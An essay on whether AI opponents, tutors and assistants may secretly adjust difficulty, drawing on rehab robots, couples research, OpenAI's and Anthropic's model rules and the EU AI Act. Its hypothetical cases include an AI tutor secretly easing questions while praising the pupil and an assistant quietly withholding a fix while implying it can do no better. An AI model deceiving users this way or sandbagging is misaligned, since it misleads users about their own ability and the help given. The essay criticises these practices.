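A better example is a robot for people recovering the use of an arm, which Adar describes in Vice's *If My Smartphone Was Really That Smart It Would Lie To Me*. If a patient moved her arm 10 degrees yesterday and reaches 10 again today, the robot shows 9. She knows she can do at least 10, so she tries harder and gets to 11. Shim and Arkin (2016) tested a robot that deceived elderly people for their own benefit during a task combining movement and thinking, and reported that the deception helped. Other experiments with deceptive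 robots have had mixed results, and in some, people trusted the robot less.

The arm robot understates what the patient has done, which makes her do more. Hidden difficulty adjustment in games often does the opposite. For example, a game that secretly weakens its enemies lets the player do less and overstates what she has done. If she finds out, she learns that she had help, while a patient who finds out about the robot learns that her arm is stronger than she thought.

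It also matters whether telling the truth would have worked as well. A home for the elderly in Düsseldorf has a fake bus stop outside, where residents with dementia who want to go home wait for a bus until someone gently invites them back inside. Explaining the situation to them might achieve nothing. Most people who play chess against a computer would understand a sentence about how strong it is, so deceiving them is harder to justify.

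### Support that nobody notices

The best psychological argument for secrecy comes from research on couples. In a study published in 2000, Niall Bolger and colleagues asked couples to keep separate diaries while one of them prepared for the bar exam, which law graduates must pass to practise. Each day, the examinee recorded their mood and whether their partner had supported them, and the partner recorded whether they had given support. The researchers counted support as invisible if only the partner reported it.

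Examinees tended to feel more depressed after support they had noticed and less depressed after support that only their partners reported. One explanation is that noticing help makes a person feel less capable, or guilty about being a burden, while someone who doesn't notice it gets the benefit without those feelings.

This wasn't an experiment, so the explanation could be wrong. Partners may offer obvious comfort mainly when an examinee is already miserable. Researchers tried to deal with this in a larger study by having 312 law graduates record their mood in the morning as well as the evening over the five weeks before their exam. But a partner who can see a bad day coming may still offer more comfort on that day. Invisible support is also hard to measure, since some partners may have reported help they never gave.

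Even if the explanation is right, it supports only some kinds of hidden help. A partner who quietly cooks dinner for someone studying for an exam doesn't make the exam or the practice questions any easier, so practice scores still show how well prepared that person is. An AI tutor could similarly choose a clearer example or suggest a break at a good moment. But a tutor that secretly replaces hard questions with easy ones also changes the score the pupil uses to judge herself.

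### What the user loses

Suppose a chess site offers a student an opponent rated 1400 but secretly lowers its strength to 1200 after she loses a few games. She then scores 50 percent and concludes that she plays at 1400. The secrecy makes her practice more pleasant, but it also leads her to enter a nine-round tournament against people who really are rated 1400, where she expects 4.5 points and is likely to get about 2.2.

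She also can't ask for the stronger opponent back if the program has misjudged her, perhaps because she had a cold when she lost. If she finds out later, she may doubt her earlier wins. Most players don't seem to mind finding out much, at least about simple games, but she would have less reason to trust the site's later claims, even a true one that she had no help in her best game.

The loss of trust is more serious for a general assistant than for a chess program, because the same assistant may play chess with her and check her tax return. If she learns that it let her win, she may reasonably wonder whether it also spared her bad news about the tax return. Adar, who has collected hundreds of examples of deceptive design, still told Vice that transparency and honesty are generally the best option.

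### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Under OpenAI's published rules for its models, the *Model Spec* (2025), a model should by default not mislead users, either through false statements or through "lying by omission", which means deliberately withholding information that would materially change what the user believes. It should be open about its actions, especially any that a reasonable user would find surprising. Unless someone explicitly instructs it to, it must not secretly pursue a goal that affects what it writes or how it treats the user.

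The exception for explicit instructions is large. A developer (a company that builds a product on the model) can override the default. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer wants to conceal that a bot called Fred is based on GPT-4. When a user asks, the approved reply is that Fred isn't sure. OpenAI warns that misleading people with a model may break its usage policies, but it doesn't expect the model to enforce them by refusing. A game studio could therefore probably instruct a model to ease off against struggling players and keep quiet about it.

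However, a model may not decide to do this by itself. OpenAI lets its models assume that people have a weak preference for self-actualization, but that assumption must never override an instruction. A model must not pursue aims that its instructions neither state nor imply, even for the user's benefit, and it must not try to raise OpenAI's revenue. These rules date from October 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 without mentioning any change to the rule on lying. The August update added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

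Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. It trains its model, Claude, on a document called a constitution, which explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. Anthropic wants Claude to meet high standards of honesty and to treat users as intelligent adults "capable of deciding what is good for them". Under the constitution, when Claude takes on a task, it should either do its best or make clear where it is doing less, though it need not say why.

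The constitution has a useful test for dependence as well, which is whether the person would approve of it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may be happy never to learn how to write it, but if she has said she wants to become a better programmer, Claude should take that into account.

Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as intended. Their rules show what they are aiming for and give users grounds to complain when a model falls short.

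### Applying the rules to an opponent, a tutor and an assistant

An AI opponent that plays a weak chess move on purpose hasn't lied, because a move isn't a statement. If the user asked for an easy game, it is doing what she wanted. If she asked for its best play and it eases off after she loses twice, it has replaced her goal with its own, which breaks OpenAI's default rule. It would also break Anthropic's rule on reduced help if it let her think it was still trying its hardest.

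Many people will ask only for "a game". They probably want an opponent they can beat, so playing at roughly their level is a sensible default. The AI can tell them it is doing this in one sentence before the first move. If a user asks afterwards whether the AI let her win, it should tell her the truth.

Children make that harder. When a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, OpenAI approves of a reply that some people believe in her and some don't, because the user may be a child or a parent with a child listening. In online surveys about imagined deceptions by people and robots, whether respondents found a deception acceptable depended partly on the age of the person deceived and the level of risk. A six-year-old's question about whether an AI let her win differs from the tooth fairy question because it is about her own ability, and the truth needn't hurt. The AI can honestly say, "I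 played on an easy level, and you found the winning moves yourself," and she can be proud of that.

OpenAI gives an example that fits the case of a tutor almost exactly. A developer sets up a maths tutor for a ninth-grade pupil and tells it to give hints instead of solutions. The pupil has to find the sides of a garden that is 3 metres longer than it is wide and has an area of 40 square metres. She tells the tutor to ignore its instructions and solve the problem. The approved reply offers to solve it together and asks how she would turn the description into an equation.

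The tutor doesn't mention the developer's instruction, but the pupil can see that it hasn't given her the answer she asked for. She could complain to her teacher or solve the problem elsewhere. If the tutor instead gave her easier garden problems and told her she was doing well at ninth-grade algebra, she couldn't tell that it had reduced the difficulty. By default, that would count as lying by omission. A developer could still order it, so the pupil's protection depends largely on the company that sells the tutor. OpenAI's principles for teenagers, added in December 2025, require ChatGPT to be transparent with them, but a school may well use another company's product.

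The rules are clearest for an assistant. Suppose a programmer asks for a bug fix, and the assistant could provide one but gives her a vague hint to help her learn. If it implies that the hint is the best it can do, it breaks both companies' rules. It may offer the hint openly and let her ask for the fix. Some products already make such offers, including OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which offers users who have used 90 percent of their allowance a switch to a smaller model.

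### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2, 2025. Since August of that year, companies that break the ban have faced fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Hidden difficulty adjustment would rarely meet all the conditions of the ban. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. These must aim to materially distort people's behaviour, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. They must also lead people to make a decision they otherwise wouldn't have made, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

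A boss that secretly loses some of its health may deceive the player, but the harm is far from significant. The chess pupil who enters the wrong tournament loses a weekend and perhaps an entry fee. The ban comes closer to covering a game that secretly gets harder when it detects that a player is likely to pay, if she ends up spending money she can't afford. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, so a game that did this to children would be at greater risk of being banned. That ban also requires a material distortion of behaviour and significant harm.

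A tutor could do serious damage by wrongly convincing a pupil that she was ready for an exam that decides her university place. But a regulator would have to show that the deception had distorted her decision to stop revising, not just that the tutor was bad. The ban therefore leaves developers free to hide the adjustment in most opponents and tutors, so their own policies matter more.

### Between secrecy and constant announcements

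A designer who rejects secrecy doesn't have to announce every change. There are at least four arrangements in between:

| | General consent | Published rule | Answer on request | Report afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the user refuse beforehand? | Yes | Yes, if she reads it | Only if she thinks of asking | No |
| Can she play without interruptions? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can she tell which successes involved help? | No | Sometimes | Yes, if she asks | Yes |
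| Can she exploit the adjustment? | With difficulty | Easily | If the answer includes the rule | Next time |

With general consent, the user agrees that the AI may adjust the difficulty but isn't told when it does so. UX Magazine compares this to a magic show, where people agree to be fooled by buying a ticket. The comparison works only if people know what they are agreeing to, and someone who buys an ordinary chess program has no reason to expect hidden adjustments.

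Adar doubts that this kind of consent leaves much room for deception. His example is a map app that would tell a habitually late person to leave earlier than necessary. If she has to switch the feature on, she knows that the app is misleading her, though she may choose to go along with it. People who set their own watches five minutes fast do something similar. The deception works better if it is irregular. A patient who knows that the arm robot always shows 90 percent of the true angle can work out the real figure, but she can't if the robot does this only in some sessions.

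Experiments with informed players suggest that knowing in general terms that a game adjusts its difficulty needn't spoil it. The greater danger is that consent can cover more than the user intended. A user who accepts adjustment "to improve your experience" may have agreed both to an opponent that suits her and to one designed to keep her online. A request for consent should therefore state the purpose and limits of the adjustment, for example that the opponent may become up to 200 points weaker and will never change to sell her something.

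Designers can also hide a number while letting people know it is hidden. Pacific Standard mentions personal trainers who cover a treadmill's display so that the client runs faster than she thought she could. She can see the cover, so she isn't deceived. An AI tutor could likewise tell a pupil that it won't show how hard the questions are until the lesson ends.

Publishing the rule lets more people check the adjustment. Even if most pupils never read it, a teacher or journalist can, and can test whether the tutor follows it. But users can also exploit a published rule, as readers of the *Zanac* manual could. Publishing is also harder for AI than for that game, because a language model that decides how big a hint to give may not follow any formula, so its developer can publish only the aim and some examples. OpenAI does roughly this in its *Model Spec*, where the garden problem helps readers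 predict how a tutor will behave.

An AI that answers truthfully whenever the user asks about difficulty adjustments can avoid interrupting the game to announce them. The user can also believe it when it tells her that she won without help, which she couldn't if it kept its adjustments secret. OpenAI has used a similar arrangement. In October 2025, it was sending sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to a different model from the one handling the rest, and it said that ChatGPT would continue to tell users which model was active when they asked.

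The weakness is that only people who suspect an adjustment will ask about it, so a child who trusts the program never will. The AI also needs the information to answer correctly. A chatbot that comments on games played by a separate chess engine may deny an adjustment because it has no information about it, so the developer has to give it access to the engine's settings.

Telling the user afterwards preserves the adjustment's effect during play. The arm robot could end the session by showing the patient that she reached 11 degrees when the screen showed 10. This would be good news, but she would probably trust the screen less next time. A pupil has to be told before she relies on her results, because learning after the exam that the practice questions were too easy would be no use to her.

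Users lose the chance to refuse under this arrangement, as a change to ChatGPT shows. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced how long one of its models thought before answering on the Standard and Light settings, because users preferred faster replies. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want more thought. OpenAI restored that setting on February 4 and explained the mistake in its release notes. For 25 days, people who had asked for more thinking got less than before. No model had deceived them, so rules about how models behave would not have prevented this. The explanation was useful but came too late for anyone who had already relied on a worse answer.

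These arrangements work better together. A chess program could ask for consent at the start, play without comment, answer any question truthfully and keep a record of its strength in each game. The player would lose very little suspense. An assistant has less reason to conceal even this much, because its user normally wants the finished work and there is no suspense to protect.
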